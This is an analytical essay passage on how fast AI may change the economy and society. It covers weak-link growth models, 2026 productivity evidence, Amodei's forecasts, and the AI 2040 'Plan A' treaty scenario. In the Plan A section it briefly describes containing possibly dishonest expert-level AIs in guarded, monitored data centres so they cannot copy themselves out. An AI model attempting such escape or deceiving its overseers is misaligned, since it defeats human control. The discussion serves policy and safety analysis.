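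AI-driven change might also feel faster than it was. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save up for a computer, and by the time they bought one, they had usually tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. AI companies now release each new ability to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the resulting sense of a tsunami to bias, but later concluded that it had a real cause, because people must keep deciding whether to use each new thing while others keep telling them they will fall behind if they don't. So even if AI spreads slowly, declining a change takes more effort than it used to.

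*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is a fair objection to the essay's title. A technology could spread as slowly as electricity did and still be the first to make plans, deceive its users or have a claim to their sympathy. Accepting such machines over fifty years would change a society more than wiring its factories over the same period.

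### Weak links

Suppose a software team spends 100 hours on each release, 90 of them writing code and 10 reviewing and testing it. If AI makes writing the code instantaneous but reviewing and testing still take 10 hours, the team can produce ten releases in the time it once needed for one. No further improvement in the AI's coding can raise output beyond that. Most of the time saved comes from the early speedups. AI that writes code ten times as fast cuts the 100 hours to 19, and AI that writes it a hundred times as fast cuts them only to about 11.

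Tenfold assumes that the people who used to write code can now review it. If one specialist does all the reviewing and already had no spare time, the team releases no more than before.

Economists call steps like the reviewing "weak links". The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

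Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the limit. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, those tasks account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is close to 0, extra code cannot make up for missing review, and output barely rises, as with the overworked specialist. When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1, and making 90% of the work free raises output at most tenfold, as with the team whose members can all review. As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears. The table shows output in several cases as a multiple of its present level.

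| What AI makes free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (half of labour) | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of a process | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. On that assumption, if AI did every task that people now do at a computer, at no cost and without limit, the economy would be only about a fifth larger. Jones's latest article, in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, has the same result. The journal's managing editor summarises it in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) and adds that even this gain would take a few decades to arrive. The bottom row of the table shows how much depends on σ, since increasing it from 0.3 to 0.75 raises the cap from less than threefold to a thousandfold.

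The formula also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people and machines already there, the amount of that work getting done would grow by half, and output would rise by nearly 80% instead of 19%. Many would not manage it, because a laid-off analyst can't become an electrician overnight. But over twenty years a good number could, and their children could train for the work from the start.

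Jones and Tonetti then project the economy forward. Automation helps people produce ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes in that version become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The model no longer describes a real economy at that point, but it does allow explosive growth. The two versions differ mainly in how fast machines improve, and nobody knows how fast that will be with AI. Even the historical numbers are rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

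*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the optimist Bayesian Investor accepts that these links exist but expects AI to replace them sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presents.

So the dispute depends on which human tasks will last. Jones and Tonetti's suggestions are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The rewiring needs a person only until someone builds a good enough robot. But spectators want to watch people play sport, and better machines needn't change that. Parents may likewise want a person to run the kindergarten class. Work that people prefer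 a human to do could keep many people employed, but it would do little to slow the rest of the economy, because factories and other businesses don't depend on it to produce their goods.

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can do enormous damage. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory would not need to automate anything else. Criminals also have no regulator to satisfy and no old workflow to rebuild. Jones's point is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt only if harmful uses spread slowly too.

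### What AI had done to the economy by late 2026

By the end of 2026 AI had changed the measured economy very little. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs were small and mixed. Productivity had picked up, though probably for reasons that predate generative AI.

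The most quoted figure comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), which used the Federal Reserve's own model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the estimated gain was about 0.6%. Both figures measure only the extra demand. The 0.3% would be the same if the data centres had been built and left idle, so it can't show whether AI makes anyone better at their job.

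Furman, a former White House economist, sees only small, disputable signs that AI has raised productivity. In July he told Feng (2026), in the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), that the gain since 2019 was perhaps half a percentage point in total. He divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they hired people to explore AI and have not yet worked out how to use it. Most have not adopted it on any real scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman expects the others to follow, and thinks productivity growth could rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Growth of 2.5% would be good news for most households, but it would hardly be a break with history.

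Programming is the best place to observe the effect of weak links, because AI has advanced furthest there. If a firm's programmers wrote code three times as fast with AI, but the firm released only 30% more software, then, counting only hours, writing code had been about a third of the work of releasing software, and the rest of the work had not sped up.

If software releases rose as fast as code output, that would suggest a determined firm can reorganise quickly. Counts of code changes are a less reliable sign, because developers with a target for how many changes they propose can meet it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

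AI's abilities have advanced faster than almost anyone forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked eighteen months of predictions against results. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October, by Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

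Narayanan and Kapoor expected rapid progress in the laboratory to coexist with slow change outside it, so these results do not refute their view. Todd agrees that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. Mathematics also has unusually few bottlenecks, because a proof doesn't require a factory, patients or a licence, and a computer can often check it. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will change hospitals quickly.

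Todd's figures for use and revenue are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to set aside, because they concern diffusion itself. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. The 2025 essay had cited an estimate of 0.5% to 3.5%, but that was a share of working hours, not tasks, so the comparison is loose. Even so, customers are paying for AI and using it sooner than informed people expected. The totals are still modest, since $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's US output and some of that money comes from abroad.

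### Slow diffusion or a delay

Small effects in 2026 are consistent with two different futures. AI may take decades to spread, or the last few obstacles may be delaying a rapid change that starts once AI gets past them. National growth figures are a poor way to tell these futures apart. In Jones and Tonetti's historical version, one simulated economy eventually automates every task, while another permanently leaves 3% of tasks to people. Growth eventually explodes in the first and becomes very slow in the second, but for 75 years nobody could tell them apart from the data.

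Growth figures can help show how fast automation is happening. Growth of 6% around 2030 would fit an economy in which all machines improve like computers, and would be very hard to reconcile with the historical pattern. Growth near 2% would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although faster growth could still start later. Furman puts US productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1% a year.

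More useful evidence would come from inside firms. If diffusion is slow, any gap between the growth in code written and the growth in software released should take many years to close, as companies retrain their staff and change how they approve work. If AI takes over the reviewing and testing as well, releases should jump within months. A similar test applies to Furman's three groups. If firms that start using AI seriously in 2028 take as long to benefit as those that started in 2024, that would suggest that better models do not speed up reorganisation. If each year's newcomers benefit sooner than the last, the need to reorganise is becoming less of a barrier. Stronger evidence still of faster change would be many new companies that ran mostly on AI and took customers from established ones, because they would not have had to adapt.

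Wages would also help show whether human work still limits output. If it does, that work is scarce, and pay for it should rise as everything around it gets cheaper. Electricians and nurses, for example, would earn more. Falling pay in the jobs that displaced workers move into could mean either that too many people are competing for them or that AI and robots are starting to do them. If the number of people employed in those jobs fell too, that would suggest AI and robots were the cause.

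A new benchmark record would do little to confirm or refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because their argument never relied on AI models being weak. They were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 persuaded people to agree with them, and they said that a breakthrough the next day should not lose them supporters. Their position is consistent, but it means that most AI news cannot test it. They are trying to provide a better test by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning of abilities that could transform particular fields. Once agents have such abilities in law, for example, any lack of change in law firms would have to be due to something other than the technology, and researchers could measure how long it lasts.

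People have to plan before such evidence comes in. A student who picks a profession in 2027 will probably still be working in 2065. If AI spreads slowly, the student will have to learn new tools several times, as their parents did. If rapid change is only delayed, the profession could disappear within a few years of graduation, with no warning in the growth figures available when the student chose it.

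## A century of scientific progress in a decade

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects successful AI to change life far faster than electricity did. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes the first five to ten years after very capable AI arrives, assuming everything goes right. Scientists would defeat most diseases in that time, and people might gain the prospect of living to 150. His company sells the technology, and he acknowledged that such praise from an AI company can look like propaganda. In January 2026 he published a companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers on the way to that future. He still expected a century of progress in a decade, but he had become much more worried about jobs.

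### A country of geniuses

Both essays define "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

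In 2024 Amodei thought such AI could exist as early as 2026. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. AI now meets parts of the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks. But the medical forecast depends on AI that can direct a laboratory, which neither task required.

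### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei doesn't think millions of geniuses would transform the world overnight. For any task, he asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else would hold the work back. He lists five limits:

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a cleverer scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
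- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but cannot choose between them without more results from accelerators.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even an enormously intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many useful changes, and an aligned AI would not override them.
- The laws of physics are absolute.

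Most of these limits can loosen with time. AI might, for example, design cell experiments that replace slow animal ones, or help governments run clinical trials better.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. If powerful AI multiplied that rate by ten, five to ten years would bring as many such discoveries as 50 to 100 years do now. He doesn't assume a hundredfold increase because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. More scientists can run more projects at once, but they can't finish a two-year mouse study in a month.

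Amodei bases his tenfold estimate on past discoveries. The same few people often make several of the big ones, and biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general editing tool. Both facts suggest that talent is scarce. But hindsight makes such delays look more avoidable than they were, because nobody counts the equally curious features of bacteria that never proved useful. Some scientists may also succeed repeatedly in part because a first success attracts money and staff. Amodei, a former biologist, is making an informed guess, and he presents it as a guess.

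Some people find this estimate too low. On LessWrong's page for *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter saw no argument for why AI would stop at roughly the level of the best humans. Amodei had touched on this in a footnote, where he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks the gains will shrink as slow experiments and the other limits begin to matter more than intelligence.

### The forecasts

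| Area | Forecast for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | Amodei's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant hospital strains may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most living patients | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may be the last to go |
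| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Scientists may not know within the decade that they have succeeded |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Health in poor countries | About half of the benefits reach even the poorest countries | This needs a huge effort from governments and charities |
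| Growth in poor countries | 20% a year | A "dream scenario", not the default |

Some of these forecasts exceed a century of progress at the old rate. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%.

The gap is wider for lifespan. Amodei calls a doubling to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. Another gain of 35 years would take it only to 110. Biohub's *Can We Cure All Diseases in Our Children's Lifetime?* estimates that life expectancy has risen by a quarter of a year per year, and expects it to reach about 100 by the end of the century if this continues. At that rate, reaching 150 would take another 300 years of progress. Amodei acknowledges that much of the earlier gain came from preventing childhood deaths, whereas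 further large gains would have to come from slowing ageing. He points to drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50%, but nobody has yet done anything similar for people.

The growth forecast is a hope. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. Growing at 20% a year, it would reach $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level now. Because the population is also growing, total output would have to grow even faster. In the past, new technology has often widened the gap between rich and poor countries at first. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that Britain's output per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Amodei's counterexample is the mobile phone, which spread through Africa quickly without charity, but a phone network requires much less from a government than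 a hospital system or an export industry does.

### A drug that AI has already found

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest test before approval. Even if all goes well, finishing the trial and getting the drug approved will probably take another three to four years, so doctors could be prescribing it by 2029 or 2030. Generative AI helped Insilico develop the drug and find the molecule quickly, but the company had settled on that molecule by early 2021, so on that estimate testing and approval will have taken about nine years.

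The Chinese financial news report *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (金融界, 2026) says that doctors in the trial will give 320 patients at 47 centres in China either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. A country of geniuses might find all 320 patients in a week and write the application for approval overnight, but it would still have to wait a year for the last patient to finish.

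Amodei would reply that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so if detecting one drug's effect takes 320 patients, detecting an effect three times as large takes only about 36. A large effect may also show up sooner. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks even that was too slow. But 36 patients are too few to reveal a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. The vaccines could also be tested faster than most drugs because many volunteers are exposed to the virus within weeks during a pandemic.

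How much of a century's progress fits into a decade depends on how long each drug takes. At nine years per drug, researchers could test thousands of drugs in parallel but would have time for only one round. At the one year Amodei hopes for, they could run ten rounds, learning from each before starting the next. He thinks a few tries would be enough. That is plausible for infections, where doctors soon see whether a treatment works, but much less plausible for ageing. Nobody could directly confirm that a 50-year-old will live to 150 without waiting a hundred years. Researchers would instead need biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body that reliably track how fast a person is ageing. Amodei suspects these are the most important thing researchers still lack.

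The rentosertib trial cannot disprove Amodei's forecast, because he is describing AI that does nearly all of the research and today's AI does only part of it. The trial does show that faster drug design saves little time unless testing becomes faster too.

### The calculation for all of technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in less than a decade is likely for technology as a whole. They compare human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, with the amount of thinking AI systems can do, which grows more than 500 times faster, or roughly 25-fold a year. AI's capacity grows this fast because developers keep improving the models, making them cheaper to run and adding chips. While AI contributes little to research, its growth hardly affects total research effort, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts growing at nearly AI's rate.

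By a rough calculation, research effort growing 5% a year increases 131-fold in a century. If ideas keep getting harder to find as they have in the past, achieving the same progress in ten years would take the same 131-fold increase, or growth of about 63% a year. Effort growing 25-fold a year would reach that increase within two years. Even if shortages of chips or electricity cut AI's growth to a small fraction of its present rate, it could still be fast enough. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious figure of tenfold a year for effective computing power, which would also be more than enough. They multiply yearly gains from better chips (1.5-fold), more investment (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (3-fold), then round down.

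The argument is weakest on how much progress the extra thinking would produce. Over the past century, laboratories, instruments and trial patients grew in number along with scientists. If only the thinking grew 131-fold, all the new minds would have to wait for the same equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, fastest in fields such as mathematics and computational biology and slower wherever experiments are slow or expensive. They give drug development as an example of a slower field, so new drugs, the benefit most people want soonest, might be among the last to arrive.

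MacAskill and Moorhouse call this rapid burst of invention a technology explosion. An industrial explosion is a similar burst in physical production. AI and robots would build factories that made more robots, so output could grow without more human workers. If the stock of robots and factories doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. This growth would ease the shortage of laboratory equipment. It would also change the landscape more than any medicine could, because the factories, mines and power stations would need land.

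### The last hundred years in ten

To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered or invented between 1925 and 2025 arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If politics sped up equally, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

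Politics would not speed up as much, because people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Laws would soon fall behind technology. During the COVID pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings 15 days in advance. In the compressed decade, 15 days would bring as much technological change as five months do now, and a four-year presidential term would bring as much as forty years do. A parliament that took two years to pass a law on a new technology would be regulating something twenty years out of date.

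Schools would struggle to keep up because children would still take as long to grow up. If the century of progress after 1925 had taken a decade, electronic computers would have appeared around the start of 1927, personal computers in 1930, the web in 1931 and ChatGPT in late 1934. A child who started school at six in 1925 would have been sixteen in 1935, and most of the teachers would have trained before there were computers. Careers would suffer too. Someone who learned to program the first computers at 22 would have been about 30 when AI began to write most code. If they then retrained with a four-year degree, the world would go through forty years' worth of change before they graduated, and their first-year courses could be obsolete by then.

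AI tutors and advisers could help with some of this. A legislator with a very good adviser can understand a proposal in an afternoon, but persuading voters or rival parties still takes time. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that his forecast was probably close to the most change society could absorb "without extreme turbulence". Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI might lead to a series of social transformations rather than a single one, which would leave no new normal for people to get used to.

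### Work, and the question Amodei leaves open

Amodei finds work and meaning harder to predict than disease, and says he wrote little about them because he lacks clear answers. He is fairly confident about meaning, though. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, none of which has economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. People could still spend years on a difficult project even if an AI could do it better.

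Income worries him more. In the 2024 essay, he argued that people would keep their jobs at first, because when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. In the long run, he thought, AI would become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentioned several possible replacements, including a large universal basic income, though he suspected that this would be only a small part of the solution. Another was an economy in which AI systems would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, by standards ultimately based on human values. He endorsed none of these, and suspected that nobody had yet described the right answer well.

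In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated a warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines replaced farm workers, those workers could move to factories. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same pattern. He argued that AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once, so it would also be good at many of the new jobs. He had also lost some faith in comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. If an AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, the effort of dealing with that person might outweigh the value of their work.

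*What Will Remain for People to Do* suggests that some paid work might survive, partly because people prefer human workers and may insist on human moral judgment in certain tasks, such as deciding a criminal trial. Both reasons are credible, but neither is likely to keep nearly everyone employed. Amodei notes that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects more leisure rather than mass unemployment, although so far AI has made him work harder. His experience may be typical of people whose skills AI makes more valuable, but it is less reassuring for new graduates if AI now does the work they would have started in.

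Amodei suggests that companies find new roles for their staff, and perhaps eventually keep paying people whose work no longer adds value. He also wants wealthy people to give more away and governments to tax them more. He describes these remedies as ways to buy time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought they were a better reason to read Amodei's essay than its warnings.

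### Whether private life could stay the same

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes, even though whole classes of jobs would disappear. He pointed out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake. That is a good reason to doubt that people will run out of things to do, but the farmer's descendants had centuries to adapt, and other people still needed their labour throughout.

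Altman's and Amodei's lists both consist of things people do outside work, and these could well survive. The rest of family life depends more on jobs and lifespans. Today, a woman who has a child at 30 and dies at 80 knows that child until the child is 50. If both lived to 150, she would know the child until the child was 120. Five generations of a family could be alive at once. A couple who married at 30 might have 120 years together. A pension that began at 65 would have to last for 85 years, so people would need to work much longer, but Amodei expects AI to do most of that work.

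These changes would arrive at different times. Living to 150 would still take 150 years, so ten years after the discovery of a treatment for ageing, most streets would look the same, except that the old people would be healthier. People's plans would change much sooner. A 35-year-old who expected another century of good health might postpone having children for decades, or leave a marriage that had seemed tolerable for forty more years. The population would also grow unless people had fewer children. At 130 million births a year, it would eventually level off at about 10 billion if people lived to 75 on average, and at about 20 billion if they lived to 150.

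Amodei also expects treatments for everyday anger, anxiety and poor concentration. "Perhaps the world will not be visibly different on the outside", he writes, but people would experience it differently. A family might still eat dinner together every evening, but parents could expect a sullen teenager to take something for his mood. In 2026 he added a more worrying possibility, that an AI might watch everything a person did and tell them what to say and do at every moment. Their life might go well, but they would have little freedom or pride in it.

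People could refuse some of this. Amodei opposes forcing anyone to accept new technology, but he sees widespread refusal as a problem because those who opted out could fall further behind and become an underclass. He expects refusal to fade because most people eventually adopt health and consumer technologies when they are free to choose. Some would still turn down a longer life for themselves, but they would find it harder to turn one down for a child whose classmates expected to live seventy years longer.

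## AI 2040: a slow and supervised route that still ends most paid work

Amodei expects a century of progress to arrive about as fast as laboratories and regulators can deliver it. AI Futures, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, wants governments to set the pace. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, it would arrive in 2030 on the group's timeline. Most paid work still disappears in the scenario. The economy nearly doubles every year from about 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans, counting children and pensioners, have paid jobs, compared with nearly half today.

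The deal is a recommendation, and AI Futures puts the chance that governments will do something like it at only 5 to 20%, according to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The effects the group describes on jobs, growth and politics are predictions of what would happen if governments followed the recommendation. Readers who doubt that they will can still learn from these predictions, including that even a slow and closely supervised route would end most paid work.

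### From the 2029 deal to superintelligence

AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal that China accepts. Each country declares where its AI chips are, and all training of new models pauses. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries then move the chips into data centres that both can audit. The monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

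AI Futures assume that someone hides the other 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI possible. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which limits how long the world can wait. Another limit is the short life of treaties. For example, the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after barely two years. The plan is therefore to get what people need from the deal within about ten years.

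Training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Companies publish their algorithms and open their research to outside scrutiny, but customers' conversations and the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay private. The reasons for withholding the weights, quoted in an unofficial *Executive summary* of the plan, are that a hidden project could use them to catch up and that terrorists could remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to design a pathogen.

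Openness lets dozens of companies reach the frontier, and it lets outsiders check what values a company is putting into its AI. AI Futures also hopes openness will slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. That hope looks weak, because the first company to use a new method still gets a head start. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

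The plan includes an unusual safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. China therefore puts its new data centres in Canada, and America puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese machines, but China would destroy the machines first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Both countries would then have roughly as much computing power as they started with.

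That threat is believable in 2030, when carrying it out would set back one industry. By 2037 it would stop much of what each country produces and cut off the payments most families live on, so a government might well refuse to carry it out. Society could not go back to how it was before the chips, even though their deployment would still be technically reversible.

In the early 2030s the two governments raise their limits on AI's abilities at the same time and by the same amount. They also confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and cap the number of robots and chips. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. That is about 15 chips per American, just under the number MIRI's treaty would let anyone own without supervision. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

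The limit on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI is better than top human experts at almost everything. In the group's timeline without a deal, AI goes from this level to superintelligence in two months. Plan A extends this to about five years, or longer if researchers need it. During that time the AIs work inside guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries watch them, and guards search people for storage drives. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, but AI Futures think they could contain expert-level AIs, even dishonest ones, for long enough to get useful alignment research out of them. By 2038 alignment is an established science, with standard methods for training an honest AI.

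### Daily life in the 2030s

In Kokotajlo's description, life in 2036 and 2037 is comfortable. Robots have built enough new apartments that anyone who wants a good home can have one. Goods are very cheap, many diseases have cures, and a "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages. Because heavy industry stays in the special zones, neighborhoods might change less than the economy does. A family whose members no longer work could still live in the same town and have dinner at the same time.

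Alexander reports that the dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The second figure is hard to take literally. Paying it to 340 million Americans would take about $540 trillion a year, 17 times what the country produces now. At the scenario's growth rates, output by the end of 2035 would be perhaps 10 to 17 times its present level, so the dividend would equal or exceed the country's entire output. The payment is pegged to the supply of computing power, which grows faster than everything else, so the $1.6 million probably measures how much computing it would buy rather than how much housing or food.

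Kokotajlo expects politics to change more than the streets do, with today's factions disappearing and new ones forming around questions that nobody argues about now. Some ideologies would fade and others would grow out of ideas that AIs had discovered, much as the Industrial Revolution changed people's religions as well as their incomes. He accepts that human minds would still slow social change, but people would be talking to assistants that think a hundred times faster, so he expects the pace to fall somewhere in between. He calls the result "bewildering and scary", though possibly good.

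In AI 2040, AI forecasters with public track records become a new source of advice for voters and politicians. AI Futures also expect reliable lie detectors from about 2037, for people as well as machines. A president could then prove that the country was not running a secret AI project. Once a test is cheap and accurate, refusing it looks like an admission of guilt. Employers, police officers and jealous partners would want to use it too, so private life would change even for people who had never thought about AI treaties.

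### What doubles and what does not

An economy that doubles every year for seven years grows 128-fold, so 1% of it is then 1.28 times the whole original economy. If American output grew that much, a government that collected 1% of it could pay every citizen about $120,000 a year, more than average output per person today. The scenario comes close to this pace, since output growing at 85% a year doubles in about thirteen and a half months. A footnote that one reader quoted under the AI Futures announcement gives a figure of about 200-fold for world output growth during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

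Alexander concludes that there would be enough surplus to satisfy everyone. That is right for anything robots can make more of, including medicine, clothes and most housing, but people also want some things that robots can't make more of.

Suppose a town of a thousand families has fifty houses on a lake. If everyone's income rises 128-fold, the same fifty families can still outbid the rest for those houses. If the incomes of people who own capital rise ten times faster than the dividend, families who rely on the dividend fall further behind, and one renting by the lake may have to leave even though it has become far richer. Robots can make land in general less scarce by building taller towers and faster trains, but homes in the old town or next door to a person's grandparents would remain scarce.

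Status also depends on rank. Half of all people will have less than the median income however large the median is. Political power depends mostly on shares too. Economic growth doesn't add seats to the US Senate, and a donation sways a campaign only if it is large relative to other donations. Countries face the same problem. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. China could feel threatened even though its own wealth was doubling every year. Plan A therefore has countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year.

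### Income when few people earn wages

Workers' share of the US economy was shrinking before AI had much effect on it. Fortune (2026) reports that the share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist of EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom.

Workers can earn more money from a smaller share of a much larger economy. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) calculates how far their share could fall before they would have done better without AI. The table shows the results over ten years, assuming that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would get 60% of it. The last row extends Tabarrok's method to the 200-fold rise described in AI 2040.

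| Growth with AI | Output after ten years | Workers' share could fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.2 times | 60% |
| 5% a year | 1.6 times | 45% |
| 10% a year | 2.6 times | 28% |
| 70% a year | 200 times | 0.4% |

The last column also shows the share of output a government would have to hand out, if nobody earned wages, to leave workers as well off as they would have been without AI. That share is 45% at 5% growth but only 0.4% at AI 2040's growth rate. These totals don't show how income would be divided. In AI 2040, 8% of Americans would share whatever wages remained, and everyone else would need another source of income.

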